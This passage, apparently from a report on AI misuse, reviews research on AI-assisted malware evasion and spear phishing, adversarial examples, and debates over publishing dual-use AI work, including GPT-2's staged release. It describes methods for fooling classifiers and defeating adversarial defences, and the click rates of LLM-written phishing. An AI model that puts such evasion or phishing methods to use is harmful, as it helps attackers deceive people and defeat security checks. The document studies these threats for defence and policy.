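The largest difference, for ransomware, was about six files in 200, which could easily be chance. Random changes also worked about as well against commercial products. In the general collection, 54 of the 65 antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged a typical original file. That number fell to 26 after the trained program's changes and to 16 after random changes. The experiment revealed a weakness in antivirus software, but a criminal could have exploited it without machine learning.

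Anderson and colleagues also reported that only eight of the ten altered files they ran worked. After they retrained the classifier on successful evasions, the evasion rate for ransomware fell from 12% to 8%. However, they noted that their editing software left recognisable marks, so the classifier may have learned partly to spot the software. They released their code so that other companies could test their own classifiers.

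Earlier researchers had reported evasion rates of up to 100%, but Anderson and colleagues point out that those researchers usually had more information about the classifier or its verdicts. Some had altered only the list of numbers a classifier uses to describe a file, and never produced a file that a computer could run.

### GPT-3 and a human team

By 2021 researchers no longer had to train their own text generators. Lim and three colleagues at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, used two commercial AI services. One inferred a person's personality from public profiles and produced advice on how to approach that person. The other, GPT-3, turned that advice and a short instruction into an e-mail.

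*Turing in a Box* (Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compared this workflow with a manual one in three authorised exercises. According to SC Media, the team told Black Hat that the AI workflow had "significantly outperformed" the manual one in two of the three. People selected and edited GPT-3's first drafts, which the team found impressive but unreliable, so the exercises did not directly compare GPT-3 with human writers. One draft persuasively cited Singapore's data-protection law but asked the recipient to return a form by a date in 2018.

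The exercises had two stages. In the first, each workflow sent mass phishing e-mails to 25, 117 and 10 targets in the three exercises respectively. In the second, the AI workflow sent personalised e-mails to groups of only 5, 10 and 2 people who had proved susceptible, so a single click in the first exercise changed the click rate by 20 percentage points. The team sent no spear phishing from the manual workflow in the second stage because it had done poorly in the first. The results therefore contain no human comparison for personalised e-mails, where GPT-3 was supposed to help most.

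Larger phishing experiments were feasible at the time if an employer was willing to take part. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes one in which a company sent eight simulated attacks to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months, with the first six in random order. But these were ordinary phishing e-mails that did not require research on each recipient.

### Attacks on AI systems

The GovTech team used AI to attack people. Security researchers often discussed such work together with attacks on AI systems, which may not require AI at all. Anderson and colleagues combined the two by training one program to fool another. The two kinds of attack need different defences, because even a classifier that nobody could fool would not stop GPT-3 from writing a convincing e-mail.

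Academic researchers concentrated on attacks against AI systems. Some studied data poisoning, which Solaiman and colleagues blamed for the chatbot Tay's abusive output. Far more wrote about adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker designs to make a trained system err. In 2013, researchers found that tiny changes to a photograph, often invisible to a person, could make an image classifier mislabel it.

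Most of the research on defences posed the problem in the same way. Take an image x with the correct label y. The attacker looks for a change δ that makes the classifier as wrong as possible while keeping the change small:

maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

L measures the classifier's error, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and ε is the largest change allowed. Researchers apply the attack to a set of test images and count how many the classifier gets wrong. They can then propose a defence and see whether the number falls.

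The problem of small image changes that fool classifiers attracted academics partly because it was easy to study. A student could download standard images, run the attack and compare the score with everybody else's, whereas a phishing experiment needs human subjects, some deception and usually the consent of an employer or university. The problem was also scientifically interesting, whether or not criminals cared about it, because it showed that classifiers don't recognize images the way people do.

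In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that these convenient rules had little to do with security. They counted well over fifty papers on defences that followed the rules, but found no convincing case of a real attacker who needed a change to be undetectable.

The most popular example in the literature was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car would misread it. Gilmer and colleagues argued that a vandal could instead cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow down in the wind, so a car has to cope with missing ones anyway. Gilmer and colleagues made similar objections to other examples. A driver who wants to avoid speeding fines can obscure the number plate, and a forger who tricks a cash machine into misreading a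 cheque still has to get past the bank's staff.

Gilmer and colleagues also showed that a defence could score well in standard tests and still be easy to defeat. The best defence for a standard set of handwritten digits had withstood many attacks under the usual rules, which limit how much an attacker can change an image. When they ignored that limit and altered only the background, leaving each digit perfectly legible, the defence failed every time. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked, typically within six attempts. Many defences also increased the number of mistakes on unaltered images, which helps an attacker who submits ordinary pictures until one gets through.

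Gilmer and colleagues exempted from their criticism older work on spam, malware and network intrusion, where real attackers existed and researchers had studied what they did. They also described realistic attacks on image and video systems. For instance, people who illegally stream boxing matches crop or re-film the picture to escape copyright filters, and their viewers tolerate the obvious changes. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, had helped devise the small-change problem as a deliberately simple exercise. He still thought such research could be useful basic science and might later benefit security.

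Anderson and colleagues did fairly well by these standards, since their attacker had limited information and had to produce a working file. But they allowed only ten changes, partly to stay within the spirit of research on small alterations and partly for practical reasons, such as avoiding long repetitive edits that would be easy to recognise. A malware author would also want to avoid being recognised, but has no reason to keep the changes small for their own sake.

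### From demonstration to use

One success is enough to show that an attack is possible, so Seymour and Tully's lack of a control group doesn't matter for that purpose. A demonstration can also show roughly how much time and money an attack takes, if the researchers record both. Showing that AI works better than the alternative, however, requires controls.

Even a well-controlled demonstration cannot show that criminals have adopted a technique. They may not know about it, may lack the skills to use it, or may already have an easier method. McGill University noted in 2016 that there was no reason to think criminals were using a system like SNAP_R.

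Evidence that criminals have adopted AI has to come from investigating them. *Deceptive by Design* (2026), a report by C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, describes compounds in South-East Asia and elsewhere that house hundreds of thousands of scammers, many of them victims of human trafficking. The workers use deepfakes, machine translation, mass messaging and other automation tools. AI here assists a very large human workforce, which none of the researchers' prototypes had included. These tools are closer to the services GovTech rented than to DeepLocker.

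### AI-written phishing in 2026

Two studies published in 2026 supply the comparisons that the early phishing demonstrations lacked. Their results appear to conflict.

In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, told them to expect targeted marketing e-mails, and randomly assigned them to four groups. Of those who received a lightly adapted spam message, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% for an e-mail written by human experts, 54% for e-mails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself, and 56% when people checked and corrected the AI's work.

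The large difference between spam and the other e-mails is convincing, but the tie between AI and experts is less so. Each group had about 25 members, so a measured click rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate between about 35% and 70%. A formatting error also altered the links in 11 of the 24 expert e-mails, yet these had a click rate of 72%, while the reported figures imply a rate of only about 38% for the correctly formatted ones. The experts also wrote a single message meant to appeal to many kinds of researcher, while the AI tailored each e-mail to its recipient.

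The savings in labour were clearer. Researching and writing a personalised e-mail took about 34 minutes by hand, compared with less than three minutes of human time when people checked the AI's work. Full automation cost about four cents per message. This supports the cost argument that Brundage and colleagues made in 2018. But when Heiding and colleagues estimated a phisher's profits, they had to use the rate at which clicks turn into money in legitimate marketing, because nobody had a credible figure for fraud.

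The researchers also tested AI as a defence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in 2024, detected about 97% of 363 phishing e-mails and raised no false alarms. However, the test included only 18 legitimate e-mails, so it cannot rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 15%, which would be too high for office use.

In the larger study, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent simulated phishing e-mails to about 7,700 people at a university as part of its security training. Generic e-mails had a click rate of 3.9%, whether a person or a language model wrote them. The rate was 10.0% for e-mails personalised by a model and 24.2% for those personalised by people. Automated personalisation cost about three cents per e-mail.

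AI matched human experts in one study but did less than half as well in the other. Differences in design probably explain much of the gap. Heiding and colleagues used a leading commercial model and gave it each participant's university and field of study. Czybik and colleagues started with only an e-mail address, looked at no more than five web pages per person, and ran freely available models on their own computers, as a cautious criminal might. Their human writers also tailored each message, while the experts in Heiding's smaller study did not.

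The people in the two experiments also differed. The generic message drew three times as many clicks in Heiding's group, whose members had signed up to receive e-mails, as in the other. Comparisons within each experiment are therefore more reliable than comparisons between them. Both experiments measured only clicks. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) reports how people judge personalised phishing messages and what they say they would do, and distinguishes these answers from behaviour in the field. A click is better evidence than a stated intention, but it does not show that a password would have been stolen.

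For generic phishing, AI seems to match human writers. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compared the two among roughly 9,000 employees of another large university, and Czybik and colleagues cite similar research as evidence that they can be equally effective. AI's clearest advantage is that it makes personalised messages cheap to produce. Czybik and colleagues deliberately avoided optimising their attack and regard 10% as a conservative estimate. They think the human result of 24.2% suggests how much automated phishing could improve with better models.

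## Whether to publish research that can be misused

Anderson and colleagues released their malware-disguising code for security companies, but criminals could get it just as easily. The same conflict arises whenever research could help an attacker. Machine-learning researchers began to argue about it seriously in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only its smallest version. Their field had a strong norm of sharing papers, code, data and trained models freely, and no agreed procedure for making exceptions.

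### What to release, when and to whom

Researchers have more options than publishing everything or nothing. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, separated three decisions: what to release, when to release it and who may have it. The paper is about synthetic media (text, images, audio or video that AI generates or alters), but most of its analysis applies to machine learning in general.

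The choice of what to release matters because attackers lack different things. The table combines Ovadya and Whittlestone's analysis with Shevlane and Dafoe's, from *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020).

| What researchers release | Attackers who gain most | What defenders gain |
|---|---|---|
| The idea, or news that it works | Skilled groups that had not thought of it | A warning |
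| A detailed paper | People with machine-learning expertise | A method to check and to design defences against |
| Code and training data | Programmers who could not rebuild the system from the paper | A quicker way to reproduce the attack |
| Trained weights | People who cannot afford to train the model | A model to study, even on a small budget |
| A finished tool | Anyone | A demonstration for people who do not program |

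Even the idea of a misuse can do harm. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this an "attention hazard" and use voice cloning as an example. Researchers who keep quiet about its use in fraud avoid giving scammers the idea, but their silence may also delay a defence, because telephone companies may not bother to stop callers from faking their numbers until the public is worried about cloned voices.

Researchers can also delay a release by setting a fixed date, reviewing the risk every couple of months, or waiting for an event such as another team publishing the same technique. They can release weaker versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. They can publish to everyone, approve requests one at a time, or share only within a group they trust. In 2019 Synthesia, a synthetic video company, worked only with clients it had vetted. Lyrebird, which cloned voices, made users read out particular phrases so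 that they couldn't just upload a recording of someone else. Hosted access later became an option between release and secrecy.

These obstacles can matter even when the basic technique is public. By 2019, Face2Face, a program that changes a person's expressions in a video, had existed for three years, but its creators had not shared the code and nobody had turned the technique into an easy product. For more than a year, only people with some technical skill could make good synthetic faces, but then websites began producing them for any visitor. People running fake accounts had often used photographs of real people, which an image search could trace. Now they could use a face that appeared nowhere else. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe this easier access as a ratchet, because a technology rarely becomes harder to access again.

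### Coordinated disclosure and its limits

Computer security already had a procedure for publishing dangerous findings. Suppose a researcher discovers a flaw in a web browser that lets a malicious page steal saved passwords. Under coordinated disclosure, also called responsible disclosure, events go roughly like this:

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the browser's maker and gives it time to respond.
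2. The maker writes a patch, often within a few weeks.
3. Browsers download the patch and install it automatically.
4. The researcher publishes the details.

If a software flaw affects several companies, a coordinating body such as a computer emergency response team can handle the reports. Delaying publication protects users while they have no defence. The prospect of publication gives the software's maker a reason to fix the flaw quickly, and the published details help other programmers avoid the same mistake.

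Both sides of the argument over GPT-2 drew on this procedure. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in responsible disclosure. Aaron Gokaslan, a student who helped replicate the model, objected that OpenAI was waiting several months when security researchers often waited only about one. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, at first said that such models were not dangerous. He later accepted that they were, and argued that researchers therefore needed access to them to guard against abuse, as in information security. The team behind Grover, a generator of fake news articles, gave a similar reason for releasing it.

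Shevlane and Dafoe thought that all of them relied too heavily on computer security. Software flaws are unusually good candidates for publication because a patch is often quick to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches millions of machines over the internet. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so secrecy offers limited protection.

Attacks that use AI often exploit people rather than software. In 2019 criminals reportedly used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone and obtain money from the company. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice. There is no manufacturer to notify of this weakness, and nobody would want to remove it, because trusting a familiar voice is useful nearly all the time. The public can be warned about fake speech or text, but people who heed the warning may also stop believing things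 that are true.

Software that detects synthetic speech is a weaker defense than a patch. To protect the company's staff, it would have to monitor their calls, which would cost money and reduce privacy, and it would sometimes flag genuine callers. Attackers who obtained the detector could also adjust their fakes until it missed them, whereas studying a browser patch does not reopen the flaw it fixed.

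Software and society differ in degree. Computer security also has human weaknesses, such as bad passwords, and some social weaknesses have workable remedies. For example, the company could require staff to ring the executive back on a known number before sending money. But every company would have to adopt that rule separately and persuade busy employees to follow it.

Fields other than AI had faced the same problem. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, showed how somebody with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key that opened every door. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks with a system that had no master key. Locksmiths accused Blaze of irresponsibility. He was following the customs of computer security, where fixes can be sent over the internet, but locksmiths would have had to visit each building to replace the locks.

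### When publication favours defence

Shevlane and Dafoe proposed judging publication by asking whether attackers would have learned the result anyway and, if not, whether they could understand and use it. They also proposed asking whether defenders would have learned it anyway, whether a good defence exists, whether anyone will work on that defence, and whether it can reach the people who need it.

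Attackers of middling ability gain the most from a published paper, because the most capable can discover the technique themselves and the least capable cannot use it even after reading the paper. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone". Its size depends on what the researchers release, since some people who could not use an equation can use working code.

They give no formula, but invented numbers show how the questions fit together. Suppose that 1,000 people would like to use a new technique for fraud. Of these, 200 would work it out for themselves, 500 could use it only if somebody published it, and 300 could not use it even then. Without publication there are 200 attackers. With publication there are 700, but it also prompts a defence that stops a fraction f of them. Publication reduces the number of successful attackers if

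700 × (1 − f) < 200, or f > 5/7 ≈ 71%

If there are 700 attackers, a software patch that stops 95% of them leaves 35, far fewer than 200. A public warning about cloned voices that stops 20% leaves 560. Even a perfect patch might leave 350 if only half the users install it.

The result also depends on what defenders would have known without the paper. If they would have found the 95% fix anyway, secrecy leaves 10 attackers and publication leaves 35. Shevlane and Dafoe think this situation is realistic on large social networks. Facebook, for example, employed many AI researchers and was more likely than most attackers to discover a relevant technique on its own.

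Publishing the idea but withholding the code could improve the balance of good to harm. If that cut the middle group from 500 people to 100, the defence would have to stop only a third of the attackers for publication to do more good than harm. But defenders may need the code too, and withholding it would then weaken their defence.

The example includes the number of attackers but not how much damage each one does. If the 200 capable attackers include government agencies that would cause most of the harm, publication looks better, because those agencies would learn nothing new from it and it would help everybody else prepare. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that some states could probably develop text generators unaided, but reply that researchers should consider all likely wrongdoers, including the many with less talent and computing power.

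Shevlane and Dafoe exclude from their framework the common argument that withholding a result is pointless because another team will soon publish it. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to adopt, because if every team assumes that another will publish, the field will publish everything. This is sensible advice for a conference or a professional society, but it is less convincing for a researcher who knows that a rival's paper will appear next week, since withholding would then be a sacrifice that prevents almost nothing. Ovadya and Whittlestone list "defectors", who publish anyway, among the main obstacles to any restriction.

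They also point out that two papers that are harmless separately can be dangerous together, and that a field can advance in steps so small that no single paper is too dangerous to publish. A reviewer who considers one paper at a time would miss both problems.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would increase misuse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They had no measurements of how many attackers read papers or how quickly defences spread, so their conclusion depends on comparisons between fields. The contrast with computer security is persuasive for scams and propaganda, which work by deceiving people. It is less persuasive for AI that finds flaws in software, because the software's owner can still write a patch.

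Their framework also covers only security. A paper that helps attackers more than defenders may still deserve publication because of its other benefits.

### The case for openness

Other scientists can check a published result and build on it, but they can do neither very well without the code, data or model. Openness also lets outsiders see what the large laboratories are working on, which they need to know to hold those laboratories to account.

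Crootof observed in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019) that closed publication favours large institutions over small ones and could concentrate control of the technology. A company with plenty of computing power can rebuild a withheld model, while a university in a poor country probably cannot. Sharing with approved partners reduces the problem if approval is fair. In 2019, researchers who received requests for their models often had to look up the applicants on Google, which was an unreliable way to tell malicious users from legitimate ones and presumably worked against students and others without much of a public record.

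Withholding a model for safety reasons can also be profitable because it keeps the model from competitors, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether safety or profit mattered more. Crootof proposed that developers describe what the system can do and explain why they are withholding it, so that others can judge their reasons. This would expose weak excuses but do less to expose plausible ones, because the evidence of a model's dangers may be in the model itself, which outsiders cannot examine.

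Crootof, a law professor, wanted researchers to consider more than deliberate misuse. Crootof proposed weighing who might be harmed, how badly, how soon and whether anyone could reverse it. Researchers would also consider whether victims would find out, trace the injury to its source and obtain compensation, and what society would lose if the work stayed secret. Crootof left open whether the research team, its employer, an independent board or a government agency should decide, and different harms might need different decision-makers. Funders could encourage researchers to weigh these factors by making grants depend on a risk assessment, and courts could do so by holding developers liable for harm.

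Crootof also warned that the irreversibility of a release should not by itself decide whether to publish. Nobody can foresee every misuse of a general technique, so a rule requiring certainty would also stop most useful research.

Ovadya and Whittlestone mainly wanted to build the expertise and institutions needed for publication decisions. They recommended common terms for the risks, regular workshops, and paid experts to help researchers assess their projects. They also suggested a shared system for vetting people who ask for sensitive material. They thought better procedures might make research more open, because laboratories were already withholding results on their own initiative, without common rules.

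The most detailed proposals came from a non-profit group of companies, universities and civil-society organisations, in the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). It had six recommendations, two for each of three groups:

- Researchers should report more in their papers, including likely consequences and the computing power they used, and should discuss consequences routinely with colleagues.
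- Research leaders should review risks early in a project and praise people who identify them.
- Conferences and journals should assess how well authors discuss consequences, and should set up a separate review for papers that may be too dangerous to publish in full.

Reporting the computing power used to train a system is useful in threat modeling, because it indicates what an attacker would have to spend to train a similar one. Early review is also useful, because a team can still change a project's design at the start, whereas a journal receives the work after it is finished.

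The Partnership separated the two kinds of review because authors would learn to disclose fewer risks if conferences rejected papers for the risks they disclosed. It wanted one set of reviewers to reward frank discussion of risks, and a different panel with wider expertise to decide whether the danger called for redaction, staged release or restricted access to code. It expected such measures to be rare. The Partnership acknowledged that a frank discussion could also guide attackers, and suggested that authors might show the full version to reviewers and publish a shorter one.

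It also encouraged AI researchers to consider an advisory body like the one that advises the US government on dangerous biological research. That board's record is mixed. It once recommended redacting parts of some bird-flu research but reversed its decision after the scientists revised their manuscript, so it is unknown whether the scientists and journals would have followed the original recommendation.

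### What NeurIPS asked of authors

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement of the work's broader impact on society, both good and bad. The organisers specifically mentioned "nefarious uses". Researchers doing very theoretical work could write that the requirement did not apply to them. Technical reviewers could refer worrying papers to a group of ethics reviewers.

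*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the proceedings. Half were 138 words or shorter. About 10% of authors effectively declined to write one, with 25% declining in theory and 2% in applications. The shortest were two words, "Not applicable". The longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, had 4,337 words and discussed misuse, fairness and energy consumption.

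The researchers also counted words and found that statements contained an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative". This measure is crude, but it agrees with another team's closer reading of 300 statements. "Privacy" appeared 403 times and "bias" or "biases" 641 times. "Malicious" appeared 113 times, so at most 6% of the statements used it. Some authors no doubt wrote about misuse in other words, but it seems to have been a minor theme.

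In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed authors about writing broader impact statements. According to Ashurst and colleagues, the survey found that the vast majority had spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half had spent less than one. Only 16% had sought outside help. Some respondents said that thinking about the subject had been the most valuable part.

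Authors had little reason to do more. NeurIPS gave them brief guidance and set no standard of quality, and they gained nothing by describing a serious danger. Some also misunderstood the request, perhaps because American research funders use "broader impacts" to mean benefits. The experiment shows that a conference can get most authors to write something, but not that anyone changed a project or withheld a model as a result. Finding that out would require following the projects themselves.

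In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that included whether authors had discussed possible negative effects. Authors could now put this discussion anywhere in the paper, but it counted towards the page limit. The organisers allowed an extra page, which authors could use for something else. NeurIPS later reported that the 2021 ethics review had led to a few conditional acceptances and one rejection on ethical grounds.

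The checklist is still in use. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells authors they need no separate section on impact but should consider the harm their work might do. Researchers who expose a security flaw must follow the system owner's disclosure procedure, so coordinated disclosure is now a conference rule for the cases it suits best. The conference refuses research whose main aim is to make weapons more lethal. Models with a high risk of misuse should have safeguards, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct before getting access.

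Such a code would do little to restrain someone who had already downloaded the weights. The handbook also asks authors to make source code and weights available for outside scrutiny, and does not say which request should take priority when they conflict.

Enforcement is light. NeurIPS (2026) explains in its call for ethics reviewers that they advise the main reviewers, who alone decide whether to accept a paper. Ethics reviewers mostly see flagged papers, and the conference reserves rejection for rare, gross violations. Even a rejection might not keep dangerous work out of circulation, because the conference lets authors post their papers online before review. Attackers may therefore have a harmful technique weeks before an ethics reviewer reads about it.

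### A drug-discovery model and toxic molecules

These ideas were harder to apply to *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, a short paper that Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi (2022) published with colleagues from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals. The American company used AI to propose molecules that might become medicines, and its researchers normally steered the system away from toxic ones. For a Swiss conference on biological and chemical threats, they searched for toxic molecules instead.

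In less than six hours, the system proposed tens of thousands of candidates. Some were known chemical-warfare agents, and others were new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers made none of them. They described the experiment in general terms and withheld operational details that would have helped someone repeat it. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026) points out that they showed how easily a system for finding medicines could be redirected, but not that the new molecules were as poisonous as predicted.

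Coordinated disclosure offered little guidance here. Many companies and universities had similar systems, so there was no single owner to notify. There was also nothing to patch, because the system needs some ability to recognise toxicity for both legitimate use and misuse.

Shevlane and Dafoe's questions are more useful. A well-equipped state programme might have thought of the experiment on its own. The paper gave people with less expertise an idea, but not the means to make or test a chemical weapon. Those best placed to act on the idea alone already ran such systems, and most of them were drug researchers.

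The warning was also meant for those researchers. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) called the paper a "wake-up call" for companies in the field. The paper's recommendations included more ethical training for science and computing students and an industry code of conduct to secure the technology and prevent misuse, Hendrix reports in *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons*. The team also briefed the White House science office, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

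Private briefings alone would have attracted less attention from would-be poisoners, but they would not have reached most of the companies and students whose habits the researchers hoped to change. Publishing the warning without the method looks like the better choice. The case for publishing would be weaker if the missing steps had been easy, or if drug companies had already been taking precautions.

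Withholding the detail also meant that other scientists could not fully check how the team had obtained its results, and had to accept some of the claimed danger on trust. The main lesson, that the system was easy to redirect, did not depend on the exact list of molecules. But a claim that one particular molecule was unusually dangerous would have been much harder to assess without evidence that nobody should publish.

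By 2026 the concern had extended to AI models trained on biological data. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a paper from that year, points out that a model that helps design a treatment for influenza could also help make a virus more dangerous. Such models increasingly predict results that once required laboratory experiments, so a published model can save an attacker some of the trial and error. The paper proposes weighing risks and benefits "upstream", early in the research, much as the Partnership on AI had recommended in 2021.

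Conference policy still focuses on the finished work. The NeurIPS handbook for 2026 lists the paper by Urbina and colleagues as further reading on dual use, and the handbook's request for safeguards would cover a high-risk biological or chemical model. But authors have to recognise the risk and choose the safeguards themselves, and the rules apply only to work submitted to NeurIPS. Urbina and colleagues published in a journal, and a company can post a model's weights online without submitting a paper.

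## How the staged release of GPT-2 worked

The 2018 report on malicious use asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publishing AI work for security reasons. Some of its authors worked at OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory that then tried the idea with GPT-2. OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019 but released only the smallest of four versions. It released the other three in stages, the last in November.

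### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages linked from upvoted Reddit posts. The largest version could write a page or more of coherent prose. Given an opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued the story with a discoverer named Jorge Pérez, an evolutionary biologist from the University of La Paz. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half of its outputs were reasonable. It also made odd mistakes, such as describing fires that burned under water.

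OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed four malicious uses the company could imagine: generating misleading news articles, impersonating others online, automating abusive or fake social media posts, and automating spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger models. It released a technical paper, the smallest model and the code for generating text with it. In the licence, OpenAI asked people to use GPT-2 "responsibly" and to label its output, but did not define the term.

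OpenAI first gave the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million weights, and later corrected them to 124, 355 and 774 million. Older articles therefore use the original numbers.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 cited "concerns about malicious applications" and called the decision to withhold the full model an experiment, adding that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". Many accounts say that OpenAI called GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", but that stronger claim came from the press. According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under an embargo, so many stories about an AI too dangerous to release appeared on the same day.

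OpenAI's 2018 charter had foreshadowed the decision. It predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing safety and policy research would become more important. No other prominent AI laboratory was saying this in public at the time, according to Shevlane's Oxford dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers and others in the field.

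Shevlane interviewed a senior member of OpenAI, whom he calls Cameron. During 2018, staff tried out early versions of GPT-2 and wondered whether they had built "deep fakes for text". Some said not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, Cameron used a laptop in an airport to generate fake news about Theresa May and Miley Cyrus, and was startled by how good the model had become. In January, a Google team wrote that its own related model might one day produce realistic long articles. Cameron assumed that Google would publish in the usual way, and OpenAI wanted to raise the subject first.

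Cameron also said that withholding the model was partly symbolic. AI was improving quickly, and he thought researchers should start changing their publishing habits while doing so still looked like a joke, because it would matter in five years. OpenAI therefore had two aims, to slow the misuse of GPT-2 and to set a precedent, and it could achieve one without the other.

### From one release to four

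In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It began to call the process "staged release" in May, when it published the second model. OpenAI would release a small version, see what people did with it, and use what it learned to decide about the next one.

| Date in 2019 | Weights in the model | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
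| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four models, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| 20 August | 774 million | A report on the release so far and a template legal agreement |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and an updated report |

In May OpenAI listed factors it had considered, including how easily people of various skills could get coherent text from each size of model, how soon others were likely to publish something similar, what misuse was known, and how much demand there was for good uses. It judged the second model riskier than the first but much less risky than the largest, and thought many groups could already train a model like the second.

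By August people were using GPT-2 to complete computer code and correct grammar, and OpenAI had found no misuse. By November it also reported that its partners had found the largest model's text only slightly more credible than that of the second largest.

OpenAI continued the staged release despite some evidence against it. In August it released a model and wrote in the same post that research on how readers responded to synthetic text had made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". In November it reported that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda and that its detector was not accurate enough to use alone, and then released the largest model.

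OpenAI named the factors it weighed but set no threshold for any of them, so an outsider cannot tell what finding would have stopped the next release. Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the final decision. He also recalled a colleague pointing out in April that the policy team was far from having enough research to make good decisions.

### Partners under contract

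Four outside groups studied the larger models before OpenAI released them to the public. Cornell University tested how readily people believed GPT-2's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how terrorists and extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect GPT-2's text after the model was fine-tuned. OpenAI gave partners the model, a secure interface for generating text from it, or both.

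Solaiman and colleagues published a summary of the contract. A partner could use the model only for an agreed, non-commercial project and could not pass it on. The partner had to update OpenAI every four weeks and submit any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. It also needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The contract limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's.

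A veto over papers that covers only safety concerns protects a partner better than a general veto would. But OpenAI decided what counted as unsafe, including in papers that might criticise its own model.

Each contract took a long time to negotiate, which is one reason there were only four partners. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models, much as some genetics projects share data. They also noted that every extra partner made a leak or hack more likely.

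The small number of partners had a drawback that OpenAI may not have expected. Rowan Zellers, lead author of the paper on the Grover fake-news generator, told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered his group only a demonstration version of the second- or third-largest model. The group would not have had the weights and could not have changed how the model chose its words, which strongly affects how easy the text is to detect. Zellers and his colleagues decided they could not do their research this way and built their own model in about two months. They withheld the largest version at first, but they published its training code and shared the model with researchers who emailed them.

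### What forum monitoring could not see

OpenAI also watched websites and anonymous forums whose users had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. It hoped public discussion there would give early warning of work being done in private. It interpreted what it saw using its three tiers of attacker, from amateurs to state-backed groups.

Forum activity suggested a fairly low threat from attackers with little or moderate skill. Some users talked about misusing GPT-2, but they seemed to know little about machine learning, and the talk had died down by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought news coverage had prompted most of it. They found a few explicit plans for misuse, but no clear sharing of malicious code. Programmers had connected GPT-2 to Reddit and to the chat service Discord, where malicious groups also organise, but OpenAI saw little immediate danger of anyone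 turning these tools into a finished malicious product.

The main gap in the monitoring was the most advanced groups, which do not plan their operations on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues considered these groups the most likely to have both the resources and the motivation to misuse GPT-2. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but it did not name them.

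Less sophisticated people could also escape notice, because the monitoring detected only attackers who talked about using the model. A spammer who downloaded the 355-million-parameter model, ran it at home and told nobody would have left no trace on the forums or on OpenAI's servers.

The design of staged release also limited what OpenAI could learn about misuse. For most of 2019, forum users could discuss the largest model but not use it, so OpenAI had to infer its risks from what people did with smaller ones. That inference works if misuse grows steadily with model size, but not if the text becomes good enough to be worth a criminal's time only above a certain size, because there would be little misuse of the smaller models to observe.

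### Cooperation from other laboratories

The delay could last only as long as nobody else published an equivalent model. In March 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI held a dinner for researchers and managers from several organisations to discuss whether companies should check research for malicious uses before publishing it. The guests did not agree, but one who had recently designed a large company's publication review left keen to look into adding such a check.

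Several companies followed OpenAI's lead. Hugging Face, which was then building a chatbot, trained its own version of GPT-2 but promised not to release a larger model than OpenAI had. AI21 Labs in Israel did much the same out of respect for colleagues, although it thought people were exaggerating the danger of fake news. Nvidia trained a model with 8.3 billion weights and kept them private. According to Cameron, it wanted to avoid bad publicity.

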